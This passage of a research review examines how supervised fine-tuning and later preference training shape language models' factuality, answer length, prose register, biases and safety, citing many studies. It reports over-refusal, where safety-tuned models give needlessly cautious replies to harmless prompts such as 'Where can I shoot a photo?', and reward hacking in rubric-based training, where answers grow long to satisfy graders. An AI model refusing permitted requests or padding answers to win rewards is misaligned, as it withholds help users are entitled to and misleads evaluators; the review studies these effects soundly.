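After LoRA fine-tuning, the model mostly chose the same tokens as the base model would have. The changes were mainly in words such as "However" and "typically", and were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence, often just its opening word. LoRA added no knowledge that GPT-4's ratings could detect. Models trained on 1,000 examples did about as well as models trained on 52,000 or 326,000 on all five qualities rated, including factual accuracy.

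Full fine-tuning changed words of every kind throughout the sentence, and the answers became less reliable. GPT-4 rated models fully fine-tuned on 326,000 examples as less factual than models trained with LoRA on 1,000. About 72% of the phrases that experts marked as false or unhelpful in the answers also appeared in the training data. When asked about the longest and shortest words in English, one model used material from training examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

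The experts then read the matching training examples. They traced 87% of a sample of 1,000 invented phrases to an example about a similar concept after full fine-tuning, and 13.9% of 500 phrases after LoRA. These percentages don't measure how often the models invented phrases, and they depend on the experts' reading. Retraining a model without the suspected examples would be a stronger test. Both methods used the same learning rate, although LoRA usually needs a higher one, so LoRA may have done less harm partly because it trained the models less.

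Ghosh and colleagues limit their conclusion to general instruction data and accept that training on a particular subject might add skills. Ordinary SFT on the figfont puzzles did add a skill.

Later training stages can also make a model invent more. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested Tülu 3 at each training stage on questions with answers of about three tokens. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after SFT and 621 after DPO, out of about 22,000 answers. Length cannot explain this increase, because the answers were equally short at every stage.

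### Answers in a single style

LIMA's researchers made their answers uniform because they expected this to help. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption with three sets of answers to the same 407 LIMA prompts: the original human answers, GPT-3.5's rewording of them, and GPT-3.5's own answers. The reworded answers keep the human content but have more uniform wording and layout. GPT-3.5's own answers are also more predictable in content. For example, when a prompt asks for a sorting algorithm, GPT-3.5 reliably gives a standard one, while people sometimes suggest an unusual one such as Stooge sort.

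The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each set, and another language model compared the resulting models' answers with GPT-4's. The win rate was 1.93% after training on the human answers, 3.64% on the reworded ones and 5.67% on GPT-3.5's own. GPT-4 had rated samples of the three sets as about equally helpful and correct, so consistency is a plausible reason for the difference.

The order was the same on programming tests, which are scored by running the code rather than by a chatbot judge that might prefer chatbot prose. Code Llama 7B solved 26.6% of problems after training on human answers from Stack Exchange, 29.8% with the reworded answers and 31.0% with GPT-3.5's own. Training on programming answers from a weaker model, Llama 2 13B, gave only 26.4%, because those answers were often wrong, even though they were about as uniform as GPT-3.5's.

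Li and colleagues also trained a ranking model to pick out the most consistent examples from large datasets. In the best case, training on 0.7% of a dataset worked as well as training on all of it. Selecting examples this way reduces variety somewhat, which matters more for stories than for code.

### Learning when to stop

Length is one of the features that a model learns to copy during SFT. Every demonstration ends with a special token, and the model stops writing when it produces that token. SFT trains the model to predict this token in the same way as any other.

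A demonstration of n tokens, counting the last one, contains n − 1 decisions to continue and one decision to stop. Suppose the model gave the end token the same probability, h, at every position. Its loss on these decisions would be

loss = − (n − 1) log(1 − h) − log h

which is lowest when h is 1/n. InstructGPT's demonstrations averaged about 43 tokens, which gives an h of 2.3%. LIMA's average of 685 tokens gives 0.15%. A model that stops with probability h at each position writes 1/h tokens on average, so it reproduces the average length of its demonstrations.

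When a real model stops also depends on the content, and it normally finishes its sentence or list first. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) raised the end token's probability without further training, and answers often broke off mid-sentence.

Training a model to give shorter answers works better. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) added a length term to the SFT loss of a small model for clinical reasoning. The average answer shrank from 256 tokens to about 70, and accuracy rose from 40.8% to 44.0%. Typical answers became shorter, not just the longest ones, so the model had learned to stop earlier. Doubling the weight of the length term saved only about four more tokens and cut accuracy to 31.9%. Doubling it again cut accuracy to 4.6%.

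Models copy long reasoning in the same way. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that adding more long reasoning traces to a chat model's SFT data improved its scores in science and mathematics. But the change also filled the model's ordinary answers with internal monologue and backtracking, which the paper describes as unnatural for a chat assistant.

### The thousand longest answers

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers, selected by length alone. On 1,030 new instructions, GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers better than those of a model trained on LIMA's data in 46.3% of cases and worse in 28.3%, with ties in the rest. GPT-3.5 had rated the quality of most of the selected Alpaca answers at only 3.5 out of 5.

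Language model judges tend to like long answers, so the researchers ran several checks:

- The LIMA model's answers were about as long as the new model's, so length could not explain that result.
- They prevented models trained on other selections from Alpaca from stopping before 150 tokens. GPT-4 and a second judge, Google's PaLM 2, still preferred the new model.
- They used prompts to even out the lengths with another base model, Mistral 7B. The model trained on the longest answers still won when it wrote 184 tokens on average and a model trained on all of Alpaca wrote 197.
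- In 425 comparisons, people preferred the new model to the one trained on all of Alpaca 71.0% of the time. The researchers had told them to ignore length.

These checks have weaknesses. Forcing a model to continue may only add padding, and people who try to ignore length may not succeed. The human raters also did not compare the new model with LIMA. Still, the checks make it unlikely that length explains the whole advantage.

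Results on AlpacaEval 2.0 suggest that longer answers alone did little to raise the win rate. Training on Alpaca's thousand longest examples instead of the whole dataset tripled the model's average answer from 586 to 1,810 characters, but its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose only from 2.74% to 3.16%. When GPT-3.5 criticised and rewrote the same thousand examples, the win rate nearly doubled to 6.00%, although the model's answers became slightly shorter.

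Some of the answers were probably long because the model failed to stop. Doubling the maximum answer length raised the average from 1,810 characters to 2,290, so some answers must have been hitting the old limit.

### How much judges like length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the bias of AlpacaEval's judge by changing only the tested model's prompt. The judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's, so GPT-4 Turbo itself should score 50%. It scored 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it asked for as much detail as possible.

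To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the judge's past decisions:

log-odds of winning = difference between models + effect of length + difficulty of the instruction

They then set the effect of length to zero and recalculated the win rates. GPT-4 Turbo's score now varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the corrected rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

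Open models trained with RLHF fell the most places in the ranking, which fits the suspicion that their earlier success was partly due to long answers. But correcting for length may also remove some deserved credit, because longer answers can contain useful information that shorter ones omit.

### What preference training adds

In preference training, the model learns to satisfy a liking for long answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, applied RLHF to SFT-only Llama models with 7 billion parameters. They sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had risen within each band. The rest of the gain in reward came from a shift towards longer answers.

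They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. A panel of simulated judges compared both kinds of model with the SFT-only model.

| Task | Tokens after SFT | Tokens after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Wins over SFT: RLHF | Wins over SFT: length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
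| Conversations | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The reward for length did about as well as a reward model trained on comparisons, but length alone does not explain this result. For general questions, the length reward increased the average answer only from 100 tokens to 118. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the SFT-only model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the usual penalty for moving away from the SFT model discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

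They traced most of the lengthening to the reward model. For general questions, its scores correlated with length at 0.72, although the preferred answers in the training data were only slightly more likely to be the longer ones. Changing the reinforcement learning settings often reduced the lengthening, but the answers were always longer than after SFT.

Other preference training has made answers shorter. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compared several methods that started from the same SFT-only model, whose answers to difficult prompts averaged 1,254 tokens. Several of the better models trained from it wrote shorter answers. DPO, for example, reduced the average to 921 tokens and raised the win rate against an early version of GPT-4 from 9.9% to 38.5%. Another method, CPO, achieved a similar win rate with longer answers, averaging 1,588 tokens.

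*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its chat model gave succinct answers after SFT, even though it was trained starting from a model that wrote out long reasoning. The DPO comparisons favoured length much more. In a fifth of the pairs, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Models trained on such data wrote much longer answers.

The developers therefore removed chat pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens. This made the model considerably more concise but lowered its math scores. Testers on the team almost always preferred the concise version, and it also scored higher than the wordier one after reinforcement learning. DPO still improved answer quality, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on length-controlled AlpacaEval from 21.8% after SFT to 43.3%.

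Reinforcement learning with rubrics can lengthen answers even more. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required particular content, but length was almost unrelated to meeting criteria about what to leave out. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), answers to finance questions grew from about 2,400 tokens to 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit. The reward matters here too, because reinforcement learning after SFT consistently shortened answers in *DeReason* (2026).

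### Whether short demonstrations help

People want longer answers to some questions than to others. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and more complex ones only when the event required them. Under the rating guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), verbosity also depends on how much detail the prompt calls for. "Yes" is a succinct answer to a yes-or-no question, while an answer that also restates the question and gives reasons is verbose.

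Long replies may also cause trouble later in a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that models did worse on five of six tasks when their replies were longer. The researchers suggest that long replies contain more assumptions, which then confuse the model. But this is only a correlation, and a model might write more because it is already confused.

SFT's share of this wordiness varies. In Singhal's experiments, RLHF added an average of 130, 54 and 35 tokens to answers on the three tasks, or 57%, 21% and 37% of the final length, but the rest was not necessarily excess. SFT alone can also make a large difference, such as the threefold increase in length from training on Alpaca's longest examples.

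Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 remove unnecessary material from LIMA's answers, then fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the shortened versions. A model trained on the original answers often began correctly and then invented details to fill out its reply. The model trained on the shortened answers was more concise and invented less. Its answers scored higher for accuracy and helpfulness but lower for depth. When both models' answers were accurate, the human evaluators sometimes preferred the longer one for its detail.

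Short demonstrations can therefore fix wordiness that comes from SFT, but later training stages can bring it back. InstructGPT's demonstrations were mostly short, yet the finished assistant still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. To keep an assistant concise, a developer also has to control length in the preference comparisons, as the Olmo 3 team did. The demonstrations should vary in length with the question, because a model trained only on short answers has no examples of questions that need longer ones.

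## Formal, noun-heavy prose in instruction-tuned models

Even a short answer can be too formal. To test whether assistants write too formally, researchers need some idea of what suits the situation. Linguists use the term "register" for the way of writing that suits a particular situation, such as a chat, a news story or an academic paper, and they measure it by counting grammatical features.

### Counting grammatical features

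In the 1980s, the linguist Douglas Biber described the standard list of 67 features of English. They include contractions, first-person pronouns, passives and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development"). Software tags each word in a text and calculates how often each feature occurs per 1,000 words. According to *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), these rates have distinguished expert writing from novice writing, and human writing from that of language models.

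The casual sentence "We didn't inspect the brakes, so they failed and we had to replace them" could be written formally as "No inspection of the brakes was conducted, resulting in their failure and replacement." The formal version has three nominalisations ("inspection", "failure" and "replacement"), a passive that does not name who acted ("was conducted") and a present participial clause ("resulting in..."). It uses "and" to join two nouns, where the casual sentence joins two clauses. It also omits the contraction and both uses of "we". The counts are approximate. The tagger described in *Neurobiber* (2025), for example, recognises nominalisations by endings such as -tion, -ment and -ness, so it would probably miss "failure".

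Several of these features measure how densely a text packs information, not how formal it is. "I should be most grateful if you would be so kind as to reply" is very formal but contains no nominalisations. The headline "Flood defence repair costs double" is dense but not especially formal.

### Continuing human texts

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, collected 12,000 English texts of six kinds: academic writing, news, fiction, speech such as podcasts, blogs, and film and television scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They gave the first passage to six models, asked each for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the results with the second passage. They dropped any text for which a model refused or gave an unusable answer, which left 8,290.

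The four instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate and nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times. GPT-4o had the highest rates of both, at 5.3 and 2.1 times the human rate. It also joined phrases with words such as "and" 1.9 times as often as people did. The two Llama 3 base models stayed close to human rates.

These results support the complaint about density more than the one about formality. One GPT-4o sentence, in which a wrestler dances around the ring, "leaning on his agility" and "evading Show's heavy blows", is dense but not formal. GPT-4o also used passives without a named agent, which are common in official and academic prose, about half as often as people did.

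Larger models were no closer to human style. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on Biber's features to identify which of the seven sources had written a passage. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model. Simpler classifiers distinguished instruction-tuned models from people almost as well as the best classifiers, but were only about 75% accurate at distinguishing base models from people.

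Vocabulary also differed between base and instruction-tuned models. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. The words that base models overused look more like accidents. For example, "Deborah" ranked high for the smaller Llama model largely because one text repeated the name 308 times.

The instruction-tuned models differed in some ways. GPT-4o tended to avoid joining clauses with "and", while every version of Llama 3 joined clauses this way more often than people did. GPT-4o also used words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people, while the Llama models used them less often.

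### Tests on other texts and models

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) used a similar method on 16 models in English and Czech. It uses dimensions, which are groups of features that tend to occur together. Biber's first dimension runs from conversational writing, which often uses "you", present-tense verbs and short words, to informational writing.

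Human texts also change from one part to the next, and in the English collection the second part was on average slightly more informational than the first. The researchers therefore divided each model's average shift on each dimension by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts, then combined the results into one score.

Most models made English texts more informational, with more references that a reader can understand without knowing the situation. They also made the texts less "abstract" in Biber's sense. Passives are common in that style, so this fits GPT-4o's shortage of them. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts, with an overall shift about as large as the difference between two parts of the same human text. The instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts, and its outputs for them scored nearly the same regardless of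 the original.

No model did as well in Czech. The best, Claude 3 Opus, scored almost 40, only slightly better than the worst scores in English. But no true base model wrote usable Czech, so the Czech results show only that models imitate style less well in a smaller language.

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, compared the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles with versions written by 2023 base models and by newer instruction-tuned models. The newer models used a narrower range of grammatical constructions and favoured modified nouns, participial phrases and pairs of nouns. The journalists used more names, quantities and verbs such as "said".

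| Source | Average sentence (tokens) | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18.2–19.4 | 35–39% |
| Instruction-tuned models | 25.6–29.9 | 1–4% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 18.4 | 38% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 25.9 | 4% |

The two Mistral models are the closest to a matched pair because they are the same size and come from the same developer, but they are different versions and had different prompts. The base model received a headline and the first three words of the article. The instruction-tuned model also received instructions to act as a professional journalist and to write one paragraph of a set length, for example two or three sentences. That limit may have encouraged it to write longer sentences.

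Instruction tuning can also remove features that people associate with assistants. For *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write ten essays each. The base version used 28 pieces of markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and four em dashes, while the instruction-tuned version used five pieces of formatting and no em dashes. These counts are tiny, but the differences between finished assistants are large. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words and its later GPT-5.4 used 1.4, while eight published human essays averaged 3.2. Instruction tuning can therefore make some features more common and others less common, and developers can change the direction of the effect.

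*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) reports no statistically significant stylistic difference between base and instruction-tuned models in any of four pairs. This is weak evidence that they are alike. In one pair, the average across 24 features rose from 8 to 105 times the human rate, yet the change was still not statistically significant. Headings alone account for more than four-fifths of the higher average, and with so much variation between features, the test could hardly have detected a difference.

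### Separating SFT from preference training and prompting

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of SFT. The instruction-tuned models had usually been through both SFT and preference training. Most also received an instruction, whereas the base models in the benchmark just continued the text. Differences in prompting can greatly affect style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt from ChatGPT instead of a short one, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short prompt.

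Differences in length can also mislead. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, analysed an existing set of everyday conversations in which Llama and Gemma models had taken over one speaker's part. Instruction-tuned models repeated more of the other speaker's grammatical constructions than base models did, but fewer once Eberstadt controlled for the amount of grammatical structure in the reply.

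There appears to be no published count of Biber's features for an SFT-only model. The nearest evidence comes from Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, who followed ten open models through their training stages. They wrote the same requests in standard, informal and formal English, among other varieties, and measured how far the replies matched the user's style:

mirroring = difference between replies / difference between requests

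Suppose informal forms fill 60% of the places where they could occur in an informal request, and 10% in the standard version. If the figures for the replies are 12% and 10%, mirroring is 2/50, or 0.04. A score of 1 would mean that the replies differed as much as the requests. These are the scores for informal English in six of the models:

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
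| OLMo 2 13B | 0.131 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.062 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| Tülu 3 8B | not tested | 0.080 | 0.027 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.422 | 0.032 | 0.013 |

DPO reduced mirroring in all ten models without a change in prompt format, so preference training made replies less responsive to informal users. The effect of SFT is harder to determine because the base score depends on the prompt format. The base models in the table received each request inside a transcript of a conversation with an assistant. When OLMo 2 7B received it in the chat format used for the later training stages, its base score was 0.413. SFT therefore either removed nine-tenths of this model's mirroring or slightly increased it, depending on the format used for the base model. Six base models were tested in three formats, and only three of them had a higher score than their SFT versions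 in every format.

The SFT-only models already mirrored users' style only a little, regardless of what the base models would have done. But these models and the later versions did respond to formal users. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.141 for formal requests, about sixteen times its score for informal ones.

The change can also be visible in a single reply. A user asked, partly in African American English, how to cope now that a new job might not pay for a sister's theatre tickets. The SFT-only version of OLMo 2 1B began "I'm sorry to hear about your financial situation, but I'm here to help!" After DPO, the model began with a 22-word sentence that described "handling a situation" as something that "presents a delicate balance". The second reply is much closer to the noun-heavy style that Reinhart's team measured, though one reply cannot show how common the change is.

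*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used checkpoints from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 to examine how much different models resemble each other. Many differences in form between models became pronounced during SFT, and preference training then strengthened some and weakened others. Both stages therefore seem to shape style.

### Where the style might come from

Reinhart and colleagues could not determine what caused the style, because the developers had not published how they tuned the models. Proposed explanations are the guidelines given to hired writers, demonstrations generated by earlier assistants, and the preferences of the people who compare answers.

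Guidelines could easily have this effect. *LIMA* excluded forum answers written in the first person, which removed one of Biber's conversational features from part of the training data. By contrast, *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open Swiss model, lists matching the user's level of formality among the aims of SFT. Neither example shows how the guidelines affected the finished model's prose. Testing that would require an experiment in which writers answered the same prompts under different guidelines.

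A model fine-tuned on an earlier assistant's answers should pick up that assistant's register, much as students copied the length of their teachers' reasoning. Milička and colleagues suspect that pretraining on model-written text has a similar effect. OpenAI's base model davinci-002, which they describe as the last one not trained on text from earlier models, did very well on the dimension where most newer models failed. But the base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall, and it may well have seen such text. If it did, exposure during pretraining is not enough to produce the style. SFT on an assistant's answers is a more direct route, though none of these studies compared it with SFT on human answers to the same prompts.

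Freeburg suggests that raters may prefer polished, well-organised prose. The fall in mirroring after DPO is compatible with this but does not establish it, because people did not make all of the comparisons. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the developers used an answer from Qwen3 32B as the preferred one and an answer from the smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected one. DPO on those pairs teaches Olmo 3 to write more like the larger Qwen model than the smaller one, so part of what looks like raters' taste in Olmo 3 may be the style of an older assistant.

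### Restoring register

General requests to match a style do not work well. Reinhart gave instruction-tuned models 500 words of the original text and told them to continue in the same style, but they still wrote too densely. When Kou and colleagues told OLMo 2 7B to match the user's style and register, its mirroring of British spelling rose from 0.058 to 0.104, but its mirroring of African American English rose only from 0.001 to 0.003.

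Naming the style worked much better. When the system prompt said that the user wrote in African American English and asked for a reply in the same variety, the model used that variety's features at 57% of the rate in real texts, compared with 1% by default. It had therefore kept much of its ability to use them but rarely did so unprompted. However, these rates don't measure how well the model used the features, and earlier research found that such requests increase stereotyping.

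Bans on particular features are less reliable. In Freeburg's tests, telling models to avoid markdown removed nearly all of it. When the models were also told to avoid em dashes, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped using them, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words, down from 11.5.

Changing the demonstrations can alter a model's style far more. SFT on authors' books, for example, removed most of GPT-4o's clichés. But each of those models learned one author's voice, while a general assistant has to choose a register for every user. Copying human writers does not necessarily teach a model to make that choice. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) fine-tuned a model on human feedback on student essays. Questions appeared in 41.5% of the model's comments, compared with 27% of the human ones, and the model repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as people did. It had learned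 that such comments often contain questions, but not when to ask them. The dataset was small and training made two passes through it, so more varied feedback might have worked better.

To teach the choice directly, Kou and colleagues rewrote replies from the SFT-only version of OLMo 2 1B to include about as much dialect as the user's request. Fine-tuning on these replies before DPO left mirroring of new dialect features unchanged and lowered the score on a test of following precise instructions by 5.9 points. Using similar replies in DPO preference pairs worked better. The pairs favoured matching replies over standard ones for dialect users, and penalised dialect that was excessive or that the user had not written in. Mirroring rose by 0.173, and replies to users of standard English contained almost no dialect.

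The researchers conclude that imitation is not enough and that the model needs the contrast between good and bad replies. But after SFT on the dialect replies, they trained the model with DPO on pairs of standard English answers. DPO may have erased what the model learned from SFT, and testing the model before DPO would have shown whether it did.

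## Biased and harmful answers: which training stage they come from

An SFT-only model can give biased or harmful answers for three reasons. It may keep a tendency it learned in pretraining. The demonstrations may be biased or show an assistant helping with harmful requests. Training on one narrow subject may also change how the model behaves on others. The right fix depends on which reason applies, because better demonstrations may do little about a tendency from pretraining. InstructGPT's bias tests could not separate the first two reasons because they covered only one family of base models and one set of demonstrations.

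### Two base models that swapped data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained each of two base models on the instruction data normally used for the other. They measured cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first described in people. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts someone's estimate. To test for anchoring, they asked the model what percentage of something to allocate to a purpose. In a second version, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model showed the expected bias.

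The base models were OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B. OLMo's usual SFT data is Tulu 2, a collection of conversations, and T5's is FLAN, the collection of language-processing tasks that OpenAI also tried on GPT-3. The researchers used LoRA to train each model on each dataset with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of the weights LoRA adds. They scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases, including stereotyping and favouring one's own group.

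Each model's 32 scores form a profile, and the distance between two profiles measures how differently the models behave. On average, profiles were 12% further apart when the base models differed than when they were the same, but only 4% further apart when the SFT data differed. The pattern was the same in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned, so it does not depend on LoRA.

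Even with identical data and settings, some biases almost vanished with one random seed and were strong with another. A single fine-tuned model is therefore poor evidence of how a dataset affects a particular bias.

The title suggests that the biases were already there after pretraining, but the scores before and after each model's original SFT are more complicated. The certainty effect is the tendency to overvalue sure outcomes, and belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is.

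| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo after SFT | T5 base | T5 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base models showed almost no bias on these tests, and SFT brought it out. Pretraining seems to determine the direction of the bias. On the first two tests, most of the models built on OLMo kept negative scores and most of those built on T5 kept positive ones, whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on. Itzhak and colleagues describe this as a latent bias that SFT makes visible. A simpler possibility is that base models often misunderstand the question, so their answers are close to random and would score near zero whatever the models had learned.

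The two base models also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment shows the influence of the whole base model, not just its pretraining text. Both datasets were general-purpose, and data written to produce or remove a particular bias might have had a much larger effect.

### Favourite answers, politics and stereotypes

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tracked a less harmful kind of bias through every training stage of Olmo 3 7B. They gave the model 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each, and counted it as biased if it gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. They then put each request into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. After SFT, the model answered with the monarch every time when asked directly and in 93% of the situations. When asked for a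 random number, it gave 42 in 73% of direct answers but only 13% of the situations.

The share of requests with a biased answer rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% at the end of training. Nearly all of the increase came from preferences that depended on the wording of the request, like the one for 42. The share with preferences that held after rewording rose only from 9.8% to 10.8% during SFT and to 12.6% by the end. The most persistent preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the least persistent. SFT therefore added many preferences that depended on wording, while the stable ones came largely from pretraining.

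Political leanings seem to follow a similar pattern. According to *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), left-leaning documents consistently outnumber right-leaning ones in training data, and the stances in the data correlate strongly with the models' stances (0.88 on average). The Olmo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as the later checkpoints, so SFT did not create the lean.

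Later training may strengthen a model's political lean. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were significantly to the left of their base versions in three open model families. That comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT, and *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that the gap could be an artefact. Base models often write incoherent text or ignore the question, which can make their leanings look weaker than they are.

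*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a popular political questionnaire, but that the political content of the fine-tuning data made no distinct difference. This suggests that partisan demonstrations are not the cause of political bias, but it is weak evidence because rephrasing the prompt also changed the scores.

*Olmo 3* measured social stereotyping with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about groups defined by characteristics such as age, race and religion. Some questions do not contain enough information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". The bias score on these questions is zero if the model's wrong answers favour and contradict stereotypes equally often. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the score was 9.1 after SFT, 9.3 after DPO and 8.6 after the final stage. For the 32-billion-parameter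 reasoning model, it rose from 6.9 after SFT to 12.3 after the longest run of reinforcement learning. The stages after SFT therefore did not reliably reduce stereotyping. The effect of SFT itself is unknown because the paper does not report scores for the base models.

### Learning what not to say

A demonstration shows the model what to say, but not which of the other answers are worse. Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary, and the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.90, a harmless question about what the user wants 0.09, and burglary instructions 0.01. If each answer were a single choice, training on the refusal would lower the scores of the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so the harmless question's score would fall nine times as much as the score of the burglary instructions.

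When training instead compares the refusal with the instructions, the loss depends only on the gap between their scores, so training raises the refusal's score, lowers the instructions' score by the same amount and leaves the question's score unchanged. At the start of DPO, the size of this push also does not depend on how likely the instructions are. An answer with a probability of 0.0001 is pushed down as hard as one with a probability of 0.01, whereas SFT would push the less likely answer down a hundred times more weakly.

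This matters most for answers that are rare but dangerous. If a model gives harmful instructions 1% of the time when asked for them, a million such requests produce 10,000 harmful answers. But likelihood training has little left to correct at that rate, as with the false word "cinema" in the Reddit example.

The calculation leaves out how training on one prompt affects the model's answers to other prompts. A model trained to refuse many harmful requests may learn to recognise harmful requests in general, which would make demonstrations far more effective than the example implies.

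### A few hundred safe answers

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, tested how many such demonstrations a model needs. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset with few examples about safety. The resulting model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. They then added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests to the training data, each paired with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

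The model's replies began to get less harmful with only 100 safe answers in the training data, and were substantially less harmful with 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the data. Two automatic scorers and the researchers' own comparisons of the replies showed the same pattern. Scores on general tests hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the model got 77.2% right without safe answers and 77.1% with 2,000.

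The safety training also made the model too cautious about requests that only sound dangerous. With 2,000 safe answers in the training data, the model responded with needless caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" In the safety examples, words like "shoot" and "kill" probably came mostly before refusals, and few examples used them harmlessly.

The form of the request also mattered. Models trained on safe answers to questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests rewritten as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." Both results suggest that the models learned to base their refusals partly on surface features of the prompt.

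In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) ran the opposite experiment by removing the safety demonstrations from a large SFT dataset. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. They also included harmless requests that resemble ones a model should decline, and found that these helped prevent needless refusals. This remedy is still SFT, because it adds demonstrations of when to help.

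The Tülu 3 developers also compared their model with three other SFT-only models of the same size built on Llama 3. The other models' safety scores were 43.5, 47.8 and 70.7, while Tülu 3 scored 93.1. All four models learned by likelihood training from nearly the same base, so the choice of demonstrations probably explains most of the difference. Tülu 3's score is somewhat inflated because part of its safety data came from the same collections as two of the six tests, although the developers removed training prompts that overlapped with the test prompts.

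### Safety scores after each stage

In the Allen Institute for AI's chat models, safety scores mostly fell after SFT. They should have risen if demonstrations taught safety poorly and comparisons taught it well.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
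| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

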